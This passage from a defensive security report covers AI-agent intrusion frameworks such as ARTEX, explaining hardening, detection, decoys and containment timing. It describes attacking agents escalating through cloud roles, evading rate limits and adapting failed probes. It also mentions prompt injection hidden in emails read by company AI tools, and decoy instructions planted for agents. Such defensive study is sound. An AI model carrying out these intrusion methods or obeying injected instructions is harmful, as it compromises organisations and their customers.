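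Automated scanners can search the code, its full history and the files a website serves to the public for leaked secrets. A team can confirm that rotation worked by trying the old secret, which should fail. Rotation often causes an outage because some forgotten program was still using the old key. Teams usually avoid this by letting both keys work briefly while they move each program to the new one, though this leaves the leaked key usable a little longer.

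### Phishing-resistant login

CISA recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, which usually means a passkey or a hardware security key. The device proves its identity with a cryptographic signature tied to the real website's address, so a fake login page captures nothing an attacker can reuse. A guessed or leaked password is useless without the device. This blocks entry through the weak administrator credentials and leaked passwords the FBI lists, and it would also defeat password spraying. It makes a stolen VPN file much less useful if the VPN also requires the key.

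CISA also recommends removing legacy authentication, the older login methods that require only a password. If an organisation leaves one of them on, an attacker with a stolen password can still get in. An administrator can check for this by trying to sign in with only a password through every route the organisation offers, including old mail protocols and emergency accounts.

When an organization requires security keys, older equipment is usually what stops working. Mail programs from ten years ago and office scanners that send email may support only passwords. Staff also lose their keys, so the help desk needs a way to replace them without being tricked by an impostor.

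Stronger login does not protect an application that accepts forged proof of login. Many applications rely on SAML, a standard in which a central login service confirms a user's identity in a signed message. The FBI lists applications that accepted these messages without a signature, so an attacker could forge them. Defenders can fix this by making the application reject any message without a valid signature, then testing it with an unsigned message.

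### Least privilege for non-human identities

Backup jobs and cloud applications can't touch a security key, so they sign in with stored credentials. The FBI's December announcement describes attackers hijacking these non-human identities because their activity blends into normal business. It advises replacing permanent credentials with short-lived tokens whose permissions cover a single task. Vehent would start with an inventory of every service account and application identity. CISA wants public-facing appliances and cloud service principals (the identities applications use in Microsoft's cloud) to reach only the internal resources they need.

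Unused permissions are a greater risk when an agent, rather than a person, holds the stolen credential. The FBI saw agents work out what stolen Azure credentials allowed them to do, using checks that took less than a second each. A person might have used a credential for its obvious purpose and never noticed that it could also create accounts.

Suppose a company's nightly job copies sales reports into cloud storage, and a developer accidentally publishes the job's key. The key might have administrator rights, because that was the quickest way to make the job work, or it might only allow adding new files to one folder.

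| What the agents try | Key with broad rights | Key with narrow rights |
|---|---|---|
| Test what the key allows | Works | Works, but finds one permission |
| Read the company's stored data | Works | Refused, even for the sales reports |
| Start a cloud machine that carries a powerful role | Works, and gives the agents that role | Refused |
| Create new login keys and reserve network addresses | Works | Refused |
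| Change the system that distributes the company's mobile app | Works | Refused |
| Add a file to the reports folder | Works | Works |

The FBI has seen ARTEX users do these things with cloud access, except for the data reading and the last row, though not necessarily in one intrusion. The third row matters most. A role is a set of rights that a cloud machine can use, so someone who is allowed to start machines and attach roles to them can gain rights that their own key lacks. Removing the permission to attach roles blocks that route, even if the key still has many other permissions.

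An attacker could still use the narrow key to plant a false or malicious report, and whoever opens it the next morning might believe it. A token that expired after an hour would usually stop working before anyone found it in the repository. The company could also restrict the key to its own network addresses, but that would not have stopped the agents in GTIG's cloud case, whose traffic came from the victim's addresses. If the job had to read customer records, even the narrowest key that let it do so would expose them.

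To find excess rights, a team can compare what each identity is allowed to do with what it has done over the past few months, and remove the rights it hasn't used. The team should also ask the owners about rights that are rarely used, or a job that runs only at the end of the financial year will fail when it is due. After removing rights, the team should try a forbidden action with the identity and check that the cloud service blocks it. Few identities should keep the right to add credentials to other applications, since the FBI lists that among the ways ARTEX users made sure they could get back in.

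A company's own AI tools are non-human identities too. The FBI warns that an attacker can hide instructions in an email, invoice or customer ticket that such a tool reads. It recommends requiring a person's approval before any tool that reads untrusted material makes payments, alters records or changes settings. The approvals use up some of the time the tool was meant to save, and a person who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

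### Partners and other tenants

An organisation can clean up all its own accounts and still be breached through a supplier, as ConnectWise's customers were. The FBI's list includes two versions of this. In one, attackers used trust between cloud accounts to enter from a partner's tenant. In the other, they stole a vendor's credentials and used the access that the vendor's staff had through their own accounts. The FBI adds that agents can map such relationships systematically and target the weaker company first.

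Vehent recommends that customers grant multi-tenant applications only the permissions they need. Administrators often approve these permissions during installation and never look at them again. A useful review lists each outside application and partner account, who approved it, what it is allowed to do, and what would stop working if it lost access. If no one knows what would stop working, the organization can withdraw access for a day to find out.

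Backup services are hard to restrict because they have to read everything they copy and need write access to restore it. A customer could withhold write access until a restoration is necessary, but that would slow recovery when speed matters. Permission to change administrators' roles is easier to refuse, unless the product also restores the user directory. Small customers may have to accept the permissions the vendor sets or switch to another vendor.

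### Segmentation and outgoing traffic

Segmentation is designed on the assumption that an intruder will get in somewhere. It puts boundaries inside the network so that a compromised web server can't connect to the payroll database or to the domain controllers, the servers that manage Windows accounts. It doesn't fix any of the entry weaknesses the FBI describes, but it would hinder what followed, such as the attempts to reach domain controllers, which endpoint protection blocked in the FBI's cases. Todd concludes that the controls held where they existed and that the agents looked for gaps. Segmentation also protects machines that can't run endpoint protection, including old ones like Ellis's.

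Any network boundary has to let some traffic through. Windows machines need to reach their domain controllers to log people in, and in one intrusion the agents listed more than 110,000 objects from the directory on those servers. Segmentation can stop a web server from reaching the domain controllers, but not an ordinary office computer.

Drawing the boundaries takes months in a large organisation and usually reveals connections that nobody had documented, often by breaking them. It therefore comes late in the order, although a team can isolate its backups and administrative systems much sooner. A team can test the boundaries by starting from an ordinary machine and trying to reach systems that should be off limits to it. The FBI recommends automating such tests, since a periodic penetration test measures resistance only to attacks at human speed.

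The last step is to block outgoing connections from servers unless a rule allows them, known as default-deny egress. Web servers mostly answer requests and seldom need to open connections to unfamiliar systems. CISA's 2026 alert mentions outgoing traffic only as something to monitor for signs of attack. But Tenable, a security company, reports that an earlier CISA analysis, based on tests at 143 critical infrastructure organisations, advised blocking outbound connections from internet-facing servers.

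The egress rule limits the damage from several flaws in the FBI's list. An attacker who can run commands on a server typically makes it download a remote-control program, which then has to connect to its operator. The rule also makes server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address they choose, less useful. Cloud machines need one more setting because they get their credentials from an internal metadata service that an ordinary egress rule may not cover. The FBI reports that ARTEX users reached this service through a flawed application.

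Default-deny egress tends to break software updates, licence checks and payment services on the first day. Recording a server's normal destinations for a few weeks gives a first list of exceptions, which someone then has to update as suppliers change their addresses. Trying to connect from the server to an unlisted address shows whether the rule works. The rule does not stop data from leaving in the server's replies to incoming requests, which is how the South Korean firms lost their customers' records.

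## Detecting an intrusion run by agents

Security teams also have to detect the agents that get in, because no organisation closes every opening. Agents leave many traces because they try many things and rarely pause between attempts. In *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, Tracebit, which sells decoys, relays examples from Google Threat Intelligence Group's guide. One agent generated 240 log events while trying to use a web application's database to run commands on its server. Another used an application's notification feature to email more than 1,300 of the victim's users, and few security teams would have a rule to detect that.

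Google describes the frameworks as giving up stealth for speed. A human intruder who has spent weeks on one target moves quietly because a single alert could waste that work, but an operator whose agents are attacking 200 organisations loses little when one organisation notices. Zorz cites the NCSC for the same description and adds that it is true only for now.

The noise helps only if someone recognises it in time. According to Tracebit, Google's guide describes an actor who needed about four hours to turn one compromised account into deep access to the victim's systems, and once did it in 15 minutes. If a cloud provider takes five minutes to deliver its logs and the victim's SIEM checks them every ten, the alert could arrive just as such a fast intruder finishes. Google also warns that detecting an attack in time achieves little if the attacker still reaches the objective.

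An intrusion at an internet provider ran at a similar pace. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reports Microsoft's analysis of the case, in which the attacker used the CyberStrikeAI framework. Within seven minutes of the first recovered command, the attacker was querying subscriber records. By the thirteenth minute, remote-access scripts were on three more servers. Defenders contained the intrusion within a few hours, which is fast compared with Mandiant's 14-day median for detection, but too late to prevent the queries. The attacker may have been in the network before the first recovered command and given earlier signs.

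### The logs that detection depends on

CISA's detection advice starts by asking organisations to copy security and operational logs to a separate SIEM, which the security team monitors and protects from tampering. An intruder with administrator rights on a server can delete that server's logs, but not a copy stored elsewhere under different credentials, and that copy also serves as evidence later.

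Collecting logs centrally matters more against agents because they cross several systems in minutes. A web server may record odd requests, EDR may record the commands that follow, and the cloud provider's audit log may show a new login key. An analyst who sees only one of these could easily mistake it for a routine fault.

Some of the most useful records are off by default. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds log changes to accounts automatically, but they log reads and writes of individual stored files only if the customer turns on a separate log and pays for it. The FBI saw ARTEX users test stolen credentials by writing and deleting files in cloud storage, and a customer without that log would miss those tests. Windows domain controllers also don't record ordinary directory queries unless an administrator or a monitoring product sets this up.

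A team can measure its alert delay by doing something harmless that should raise an alert, such as giving a test account administrator rights, and timing how long the alert takes to arrive.

### Traces of a particular tool

Some signs come from how a developer wrote a particular tool. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions*, from a company that monitors other firms' computers, lists "zz" strings and leaked intent IDs among the marks of ARTEX. An intent ID is presumably a label the framework gives a task and that sometimes ends up in an agent's commands. EDR records commands and web servers record requests, so a team can search both sets of logs for these strings, including entries from before anyone knew what they meant. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) report that the agents in campaigns they tracked for Unit 42, the threat-research arm of Palo Alto Networks,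 also left distinct operational traces, though they used standard tools.

A match is good evidence that someone ran ARTEX, although that person may be the company's own tester. A missing string doesn't rule out ARTEX, because the tool is open source, anyone can edit the string out, and its many forks already differ from one another.

Lists of suspicious addresses go out of date even faster. A blocklist from the day the original left GitHub would have missed about 90 percent of the consoles in The Hacker News' count. Many consoles last only days, so an old list may block an address that now belongs to somebody else. Cisco Talos finds that frameworks of this kind use residential proxies, which pass traffic through home internet connections, so the attack may not come from the console's address.

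The programs that attackers use alongside ARTEX are easier to detect than ARTEX itself, which stays on the attacker's systems. Cisco Talos found the remote-control programs VShell and AdaptixC2 on servers that also ran ARTEX, and the FBI lists both among the programs attackers placed on victims' systems, where defenders can use EDR to look for them. However, attackers can switch to other programs, and authorised testers also use AdaptixC2.

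The scanners that Cisco Talos names reveal less, because researchers, criminals and companies' own security teams all use them. They are nmap, which lists the services a machine offers, and nuclei, which tests for known flaws. The agents can also look a company up in Censys or Shodan, which index internet-connected systems, without leaving a trace in the company's logs. Cisco Talos expects defenders to struggle for time when they have no known indicators of a compromise, and they then have to rely on behaviour to detect the intrusion.

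### Patterns of behaviour

Attackers can change a string more easily than they can change how an agent works. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, that have used ARTEX to speed up their existing reconnaissance, credential attacks and web application attacks. Detection rules for those methods should therefore still work, and the faster pace can serve as an additional sign. CISA recommends monitoring for high-volume bursts of activity and for disabled security tools. The other patterns below come from the FBI's account of ARTEX intrusions.

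| What the agents do | Where it appears | How an attacker could hide it | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send 500 or more web requests for guessed addresses | Web server and firewall logs | Spread them over hours and many network addresses | Vulnerability scanners, search-engine crawlers |
| Check what a stolen cloud credential allows, in under a second per check | Cloud audit and storage logs | Test only the few rights they need | Deployment scripts that test a change before making it |
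| List most of a company's directory | Domain controller and EDR records | Request small parts at a time | Software that synchronises staff accounts |
| Try several ways into the same server in quick succession | EDR and login records | Wait between attempts, switch accounts | Authorised penetration tests |
| Turn off security software | EDR console, Windows event log | Work from machines that lack it | IT staff troubleshooting a slow program |

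Huntress reports more than 270 commands in an hour, about one every 13 seconds. A rule that counts commands would flag this, but it would also flag installation scripts. The rule works better if it compares each account's activity with that account's history. For example, 30 different commands at noon are worth investigating if they come from a backup account that normally runs 300 identical commands every night.

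Attackers can stay under such a limit by slowing down. Spread over a full day, 500 web requests come to about one every three minutes, which no one would notice on a busy site. But a step that would have taken the agents minutes then takes a day, which gives defenders more time. Rate limits are therefore worth having, even though anyone can evade them. The delay helps defenders less as a group, since an operator with 200 targets can go slowly at each one and still get a great deal done.

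How agents respond to failure may be a better sign than their speed. Decipher reports that when an agent's probe of a database service failed at the internet provider, the agent adjusted the probe slightly, raised its waiting time from six to eight seconds and tried again. A simple script would have repeated the same request or stopped, and a person would usually have needed longer to work out what to change. Firewalls and database servers can record these attempts, but someone has to write a rule that compares each one with the next. Attackers would be reluctant to give up this behaviour because it is much of the reason to use an agent.

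A company's own AI agents do the same thing. A coding agent that can't reach a test database will change a setting and try again, perhaps dozens of times. An analyst can more easily tell these agents from an intruder's if each has its own named account and the company records who owns it and where it runs. Signs that a model wrote a command don't show whether an attacker ran it. Huntress's *Codex Red* notes that attackers use AI to draft scripts and assemble commands, while Huntress's own analysts use AI tools throughout their investigations.

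Authorised tests need similar records. Testers can register their accounts, addresses and hours in advance. But an analyst should still call them before closing an alert, because a real intruder may be active during the test.

Disabled security software is rarer than a burst of requests, so a team can check every case quickly. An intruder may also leave the software running but set it to ignore a folder. An earlier Google guide lists detection rules for this, including one for a single command that adds several exclusions to Windows Defender, Microsoft's built-in antivirus. Administrators also run such commands when they install some database products, and a record of planned changes helps explain those alerts.

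### Outgoing traffic and calls to AI services

CISA advises defenders to check outgoing traffic for activity that is unusual for the system, because the frameworks may contact external services while exploiting a flaw or taking data. Firewall and proxy logs record the connections, and DNS logs record the site names a machine looked up. Unusual connections are easiest to spot on servers, since a payroll server, for example, has few reasons to contact a new address, while an office laptop contacts hundreds a day.

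In the FBI's one specific example, ARTEX users queried a public service that estimates the location of a network address. Many websites use such services to choose a language or currency, so the lookup is suspicious mainly when it comes from a machine that has never made one before.

Calls to AI services are of limited use for detecting these intrusions. ARTEX normally contacts its model from the attacker's server, so the victim's network carries the agents' commands but no traffic to a model provider. If the attacker runs the framework inside the victim's systems, as in GTIG's cloud case, a production server that suddenly starts sending requests to a model provider would be worth investigating.

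An attacker can avoid even those calls by running an open-weight model on the victim's own cloud machines. This may show up as an unexpected rental of powerful GPUs, which appears in the cloud audit log and later on the bill. A company whose staff use AI all day will constantly see legitimate calls and rentals, and can tell which are suspicious only if it has a list of the systems that are supposed to make them.

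An organisation that blocks outgoing connections gets an extra signal, because each refused attempt creates a log entry. The attacker may then change route, as happened at the internet provider. According to Decipher, direct connections out failed there, and within minutes the attacker had set up another of the company's servers as an internal relay. A team watching only the network's edge could have assumed that the attack had ended when the failures stopped. Internal firewall logs would have shown a new connection between two of the company's own servers. Normal connections between servers, such as those used by clustered databases and backup systems, usually follow a pattern that stays the same for months.

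These logs would have been little help at the South Korean financial firms, where the stolen data went out in normal replies to web requests. The best place to detect that kind of theft is the application's own log, provided it records which user requested which customer's record. One user requesting thousands of different customers' records is a strong sign of theft, unless that user works in the call centre and looks up many customers as part of the job.

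### Machines without EDR

EDR gives the most detailed view of what happens on a machine, and in the FBI's cases endpoint protection blocked some lateral movement. But agents look for machines that don't have EDR. A company with EDR on 98 percent of its 5,000 computers still has 100 unprotected by it. Agents can check all 5,000 to find them, while a human intruder might need some luck to come across one.

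The security team can make that list first by comparing the EDR console with the company directory, the network's address records and the cloud inventory. A machine that appears in any of those sources but not in EDR needs the sensor installed or a reason for not having it. Machines whose sensors have stopped reporting also belong on the list. Most will be unused laptops, but a server that still answers requests without reporting to EDR could have an intruder on it.

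Network equipment and some old machines can't run EDR, so the team has to watch the traffic around them. The team can also watch for an agent searching for these machines, since checking one machine after another for security software may leave records on the protected ones. IT inventory programs run the same check every night, though usually from one known server.

The published cases may make EDR look more effective than it is. Investigators know about the blocked attempts because security software recorded them, and an attempt that succeeded on an unprotected machine may have left no such record. EDR also records little when an intruder never accesses the company's computers. At ConnectWise's customers, the agents signed in to Microsoft's cloud as a trusted application, and the evidence was in the sign-in and audit logs.

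### How much one alert proves

Even a good detection rule produces mostly false alerts, because intrusions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule examines 100,000 sessions, each covering one account's activity over an hour, and that 100 of them belong to an intruder. If the rule detects 95 percent of the intruder's sessions and wrongly flags 2 percent of the innocent ones, it raises 95 true alerts and 1,998 false ones. An analyst who opens an alert then has about a 4.5 percent chance of finding an intruder.

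Now suppose the analyst checks for a second signal, which appears in 80 percent of intruders' sessions and 4 percent of innocent ones. The ratio of those rates, 20, is the signal's likelihood ratio. Among the sessions that already have an alert, the second signal appears in 76 of the 95 intruders' sessions and about 80 of the 1,998 innocent ones. For a session with both the alert and the second signal, the chance of an intrusion rises to 76 in 156, or about 49 percent.

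The same result follows from multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each signal. The first rule's ratio is 95 divided by 2, or 47.5:

1/999 × 47.5 × 20 ≈ 0.95

Odds of 0.95 to 1 are a probability of about 49 percent.

This multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the other more likely among intruders' sessions or among innocent ones. Real signals seldom are, because one innocent cause tends to set off several at once. A vulnerability scanner produces a burst of requests, a run of failed logins and connections to unfamiliar machines within the same hour. If the second signal appeared in 40 percent of the false alerts instead of 4 percent, it would appear in about 799 false alerts and 76 true ones, so the chance that an alert with that signal was an intrusion would be under 9 percent.

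Signals can also fail together. An agent that works slowly can stay under limits on both requests and commands, and a machine without EDR produces no EDR alerts. It therefore helps to combine signals that come from different logs and have different innocent explanations, such as a burst of permission checks in the cloud and a new remote-control program on a server. However, requiring both signals would miss 24 of the intruder's 100 sessions in the example, and the team would lose time waiting for the second signal.

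Reducing false alarms can help more than adding signals. If exempting registered scanners and tests cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, a single alert would mean about a 32 percent chance of intrusion. But an intruder who takes over a scanner's account inherits its exemption, so the exemption should cover only the scanner's usual addresses and hours.

One intruder session in 1,000 is probably an overestimate for most companies. At 1 in 100,000, a single alert from the original rule would mean only about a 0.05 percent chance that the session belongs to an intruder. The share of intruder sessions may be rising, however. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) report very rapid recent growth in successful agentic attacks, based on their work at the cloud-security company Wiz. If intrusions become more common while innocent activity stays the same, each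 alert is more likely to point to a real intruder.

### Decoys

A decoy, or canary, is a fake password, key or file that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so it raises very few false alarms. If 95 percent of intruders' sessions touched the decoy and only 1 in 10,000 innocent sessions did, the same calculation would put the chance of intrusion after one alert at about 90 percent. Most false alarms would come from inventory scanners, curious employees and the company's own AI agents, which may try any key they find in a configuration file.

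Tracebit tested decoys against a fork of ARTEX in a replica of an Amazon cloud environment. The agents started with limited access and touched a decoy in all 59 runs. With five of the six models, the median time to the first touch was under five minutes. The audit log records which account touched the decoy, so an analyst can start the investigation with that account.

The time left to respond varied by model. Agents using GLM-5.3 were the most successful, reaching an objective in five of nine runs. Their median time to first touch was under three minutes, and the successful runs took a median of 48 minutes to reach an objective. GPT-5.6 Cyber reached an objective in only one of ten runs, but did so in just over 12 minutes. A team that needs an hour to act on an alert would have been too late to stop that run or the median successful GLM-5.3 run.

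Across all the models, the agents reached an objective in 11 of 59 runs with decoys, compared with 58 of 60 without them. The decoys included material meant to mislead the agents, such as a fake security report that described vulnerable systems as traps, so this large difference doesn't come from the alerts. Ordinary canaries, which only raise an alert, might not slow the agents at all.

Tracebit sells decoys and chose where to place them in these runs. In a larger network with fewer decoys, some agents will probably miss them. Even if the runs were a fair sample of real attacks, a result of 59 out of 59 would be compatible with agents missing the decoys in about one run in 20. Attackers can also tell their agents to distrust credentials that look too convenient, although an agent that ignores every exposed password gives up one of its best ways in.

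Decoys work only where an intruder looks. The attackers of the South Korean firms queried a public service, so a fake cloud key would not have helped. A few fake customer records might have, because anyone trying identifiers in bulk would probably have requested one, though the alert would have come after the attackers had already taken some real records.

### ArtexPot and hacking back

NebuSec, a security company in San Francisco, has built a set of seven decoy web services called ArtexPot. Besides raising an alert, each is designed to make ARTEX run NebuSec's code on the attacker's side. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that the first six decoys succeeded in 33 of 36 lab runs, the fastest in 27 seconds. The seventh, added later, succeeded in all eight runs. The code ran in the same container (a sealed-off software environment)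 that held the operator's passwords and keys. Baldur Security, a Danish consultancy, published a similar result the same day from a single documented run with GLM-5.3.

The 92 percent success rate doesn't predict how many real attackers such decoys would catch, because NebuSec chose the six scenarios itself and tested a limited setup. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that the company used version 0.3.15 with default settings and ran each decoy three times with each of two models, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6. Attackers can also read NebuSec's published work, and a fork that isolates each task from the operator's keys would remove much of the decoys' benefit.

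NebuSec planted eight written instructions for the agent, which downloaded seven and followed none, so a defender can't expect to stop ARTEX this way. Tracebit's misleading documents seem to have worked better. Perhaps the agents are more likely to act on plausible false information than on direct instructions, but the two companies used different traps and targets, and neither tested that explanation.

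The legal limits are more serious. According to David, NebuSec intends ArtexPot for research and demonstration only and warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions. NebuSec designed its own public decoy to collect basic information and then disconnect. A company that runs code on an attacker's server could break the law even if the attacker started the exchange.

It could also hit a computer belonging to an authorised tester working for the company, or to another victim, because attackers sometimes run their agents from systems they have already broken into, as in GTIG's cloud case. A decoy that only records a visit and raises an alert avoids these problems and gives the security team what it needs to start containing the intrusion.

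## Containing the intrusion in time

Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that an alert achieves little by itself. Even if the security team receives it within five minutes, the intruder's agents are still running in the network. Someone has to cut off the intruder's access, and that person needs to know beforehand that they are allowed to do so.

### Who may order containment

CISA asks organisations to identify the owners of their systems and to designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. A system's owner is usually a manager in the department that depends on it, and should know what will stop if it goes offline. The designated person could be the night-shift analyst. If the two agree on the actions beforehand, the analyst doesn't have to find the owner at three in the morning, explain the alert and ask for permission.

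Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, presents CISA's alert as a call for speed and advance authorisation. But CISA sets no time limit, so each organisation has to work out how quickly it needs to act.

A usable approval is narrow. An online retailer might let any analyst on shift isolate an office laptop after one credible alert, and a web server after two, as long as at least half the web servers stay up. Isolating the payment database would still require approval from its owner, or from a deputy if the owner is unavailable. Approvals also become outdated as systems change. *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a template for recording how independently AI systems may act, gives each entry an expiry date and a list of events that reopen the decision, and approvals for people could include both.

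To test an approved action, the team can isolate one web server on a quiet morning, check that the others take over its traffic, and reconnect it. Such tests tend to reveal problems. The server may hold the only working copy of a licence file, or the team may need the connection it has just cut to reach the console for releasing the server.

CISA also wants teams to rehearse playbooks for several kinds of incident, including attacks on public-facing systems, stolen identities, abuse of an API's permissions, and exposed secrets. The usual containment actions work least well against API abuse. In the South Korean breaches, the services returned the records, so there may have been no stolen account to disable or infected machine to isolate. The quickest remedy in such a case is to switch off the function that returns the records, and the playbook has to name someone authorized to do that.

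### What each action does

Most other intrusions require some combination of five actions. The times below are typical of common office and cloud systems, and a team should replace them with its own test results.

| Action | Time to take effect | Side effects | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke sessions and tokens | Seconds, but some tokens keep working for about an hour | Users have to log in again | Nothing to undo |
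| Disable accounts and non-human identities | Seconds to minutes, with some access lasting hours | A person can't work, or an automated job stops | Seconds, plus rerunning missed jobs |
| Isolate hosts | Seconds to minutes with EDR | Everything the machine provides stops | Minutes, longer if a database needs repair |
| Cut outgoing traffic | Minutes | Payments, email and updates fail | Minutes, plus a backlog |
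| Sever partner connections | Minutes to hours | Backups, orders or support stop | Often days |

When someone logs in, the service issues a token, which the browser presents in place of a password. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an attacker who copied such tokens from the memory of Citrix systems and took over sessions that had already passed multifactor authentication. Changing the password may leave a stolen session open, so the team has to end the session itself. Even then, in applications that don't check for revocation, an access token already issued by Microsoft's cloud can keep working for about an hour, which is a third of a three-hour intrusion. An attacker who also has the password or an application's key can log in again.

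Disabling the account prevents that. This is better than deleting it because an administrator can reverse the change in seconds and investigators can still see what rights the account had. Windows login tickets issued earlier may still open some services for hours. Disabling a non-human identity also stops the job it runs, such as payroll, and the analyst can't tell how much that matters unless the owner has written it down. In the ConnectWise compromise, a customer could have disabled the backup application's identity in its own tenant without waiting two days for the supplier to shut the service down. The customer would have lost its backups for a while, and any credentials the agents had already added to other applications would still have worked.

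EDR isolates a machine by blocking every connection except the one to the EDR console, so analysts can keep examining it. Switching the machine off would destroy any evidence in its memory. Isolating a laptop inconveniences one employee, while isolating a domain controller could stop a whole office from logging in. To isolate a machine without EDR, someone has to reconfigure a firewall or network switch, or unplug the network cable.

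Blocking outgoing traffic cuts remote-control programs off from their operator even when the team doesn't know which machines are infected. It can also cut off cloud-based EDR and the SIEM, so the rule needs exceptions for them. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the team may have to close existing ones separately. Blocking only the attacker's current address would be less disruptive, but it is unlikely to work for long against agents that change addresses by themselves, as those SiliconANGLE described did.

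Partner connections are the slowest to restore because each company wants assurance that the other is clean. ConnectWise needed four days before it could begin restoring them.

### Cutting every path at once

Intruders seldom depend on one path for long. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which agents did in under ten hours work that would normally take human teams about two weeks. The attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions. The agents set up overlapping ways to keep access: login keys, small programs that the cloud provider runs on demand, settings that restart software containers, cloud identities, and the pipelines that build and release the company's software.

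Isolating one compromised server in that network would have left most of those routes open, and a planner like ARTEX's would switch to one of them. CISA also says these frameworks increase both the variety of attack paths and the number of targets.

Unit 42 therefore recommends "synchronized containment", in which an automated playbook simultaneously revokes credentials, ends the sessions that let one application act for a user, freezes the build pipelines and isolates cloud accounts. Unit 42 doesn't report having used this in the ransomware case. The recommendation comes from experienced responders who also sell the service, and no published results support it.

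It makes sense to close all of an intruder's routes at once. Suppose there are five, and the team needs 15 minutes to close each. Closing them one at a time takes 75 minutes, during which the agents can open a sixth. Closing all five together removes that delay but may still fail. If the team has an independent 90 percent chance of closing each route, its chance of closing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

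Synchronised containment also causes all its side effects at once. For example, a company that has frozen its build pipelines can't release a fix for the flaw the intruder used. But a team can't wait until it has found every route, because the agents keep working in the meantime. It seems sensible to take the less disruptive actions broadly and immediately, such as ending every administrator's sessions and pausing software releases for an hour, and to save the more disruptive ones for systems that show signs of compromise. The team then finds and removes every remaining route during eviction, which takes longer.

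### The time budget

Containment stops the attacker from reaching the objective only if

detection + triage + authorisation + execution < the time the attacker still needs

Triage here means deciding whether the alert is real. Suppose detection takes 5 minutes, triage 30, authorisation 60 and execution 15, for a total of 110 minutes. The hour for authorisation is Roth's estimate, which Zorz quotes. Preapproval removes that hour and leaves 50 minutes. If software also does the triage and execution in a combined one minute, the total falls to 6 minutes.

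| Response | Attacker needs 3 hours | Attacker needs 90 minutes | Attacker needs 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval during the incident (110 minutes) | 70 minutes to spare | 20 minutes late | 95 minutes late |
| Preapproved action (50 minutes) | 130 minutes to spare | 40 minutes to spare | 35 minutes late |
| Automatic triage and action (6 minutes) | 174 minutes to spare | 84 minutes to spare | 9 minutes to spare |

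The three-hour column overstates the time defenders have, because Microsoft counts from the first targeting. If the first activity that could raise an alert comes halfway through, the team has 90 minutes. The last column matches the fastest time in Google's guide.

Preapproval changes the outcome only when the attacker needs between 50 and 110 more minutes to succeed. Defenders can contain a slower attacker without it, and even with it they would be too late to stop a faster one. Nobody has published enough timings to say how many intrusions fall in that range.

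An average wait for authorisation can hide long delays at night. A one-hour average might combine waits of 15 minutes in the daytime and 105 at night. If the team had 90 minutes to contain an intrusion, it would succeed in the daytime, after 65 minutes, but not at night, when containment would take 155. Preapproval therefore helps most at night. Agents can work at any hour, and an operator who knows when the office closes can start them then.

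A late response can still be worthwhile. At the pace Huntress reports, each hour by which it shortens the intrusion prevents about 270 commands, a few of which might have reached new data.

Once the wait for authorisation is removed, triage is the largest remaining delay, and it is harder to shorten. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports Amazon executives' view that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces. An analyst who skips triage checks will save half an hour but will sometimes disconnect the wrong machine.

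### When to isolate without asking

How sure the team needs to be depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an intruder is on a server, C the cost of isolating it when there is no intruder, and L the loss that isolation would avoid when there is one. Isolating the server has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because the team pays C only if the alarm is false. Leaving it connected has an expected cost of pL. Isolation is the cheaper choice when

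pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + L)

If a false isolation would cost $500,000 in lost business and a timely one would avoid a $2 million loss, isolating is worthwhile when the chance of an intruder exceeds 0.5/(0.5 + 2), or 20 percent. Under the illustrative detection rule described earlier, that chance was 4.5 percent after one alert, which is below the threshold, and about 49 percent after a second, independent signal, which is above it.

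| Probability of an intruder | Expected cost of isolating | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | $477,500 | $90,000 | Keep the server connected and investigate |
| 49% | $255,000 | $980,000 | Isolate |

That rule raised 95 true alerts and 1,998 false ones. If each led to a separate isolation at these costs, the company would spend $999 million on false alarms to avoid $190 million of losses. Waiting for the second signal would leave 76 true alerts and about 80 false ones. The company would miss some intruders, but it would spend only $40 million on false alarms to avoid $152 million of losses.

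Each action has its own threshold. Ending one employee's sessions might cost $100 in working time and avoid a $100,000 loss if it stops an intruder. The threshold for ending them is therefore about 0.1 percent, so a single alert with a 4.5 percent chance of being real is enough to justify doing so. A team can revoke the sessions at once and keep the server running while an analyst looks for a second signal.

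L, the loss that isolation can avoid, also shrinks as the intrusion goes on. If half the loss has already happened, isolation can avoid only $1 million, and the threshold for isolating rises from 20 to 33 percent. A team that waits for better evidence may end up with evidence that would have justified isolation an hour earlier but no longer does.

These probabilities are uncertain because they depend on an assumed rate of intrusions. If intruders accounted for one session in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the same two signals would mean only about a 0.9 percent chance that the session was an intruder's, and isolating the server would be a mistake. A company that doesn't know its own rate of intrusions should use its past alerts, counting how many of each kind turned out to be real.

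L is also hard to estimate and can be far larger than $2 million. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) reports that the carmaker JLR halted production for five weeks after an attack and needed a government-backed loan package. JLR said it had shut down its own systems to limit the attack, so the losses from those five weeks include some of the cost of containment as well as damage from the attack. Chatham House adds that smaller companies have thinner financial buffers. If a $2 million loss would bankrupt a company, it has reason to isolate at a probability below 20 percent, unless the outage could also bankrupt it.

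### False alarms and deliberate ones

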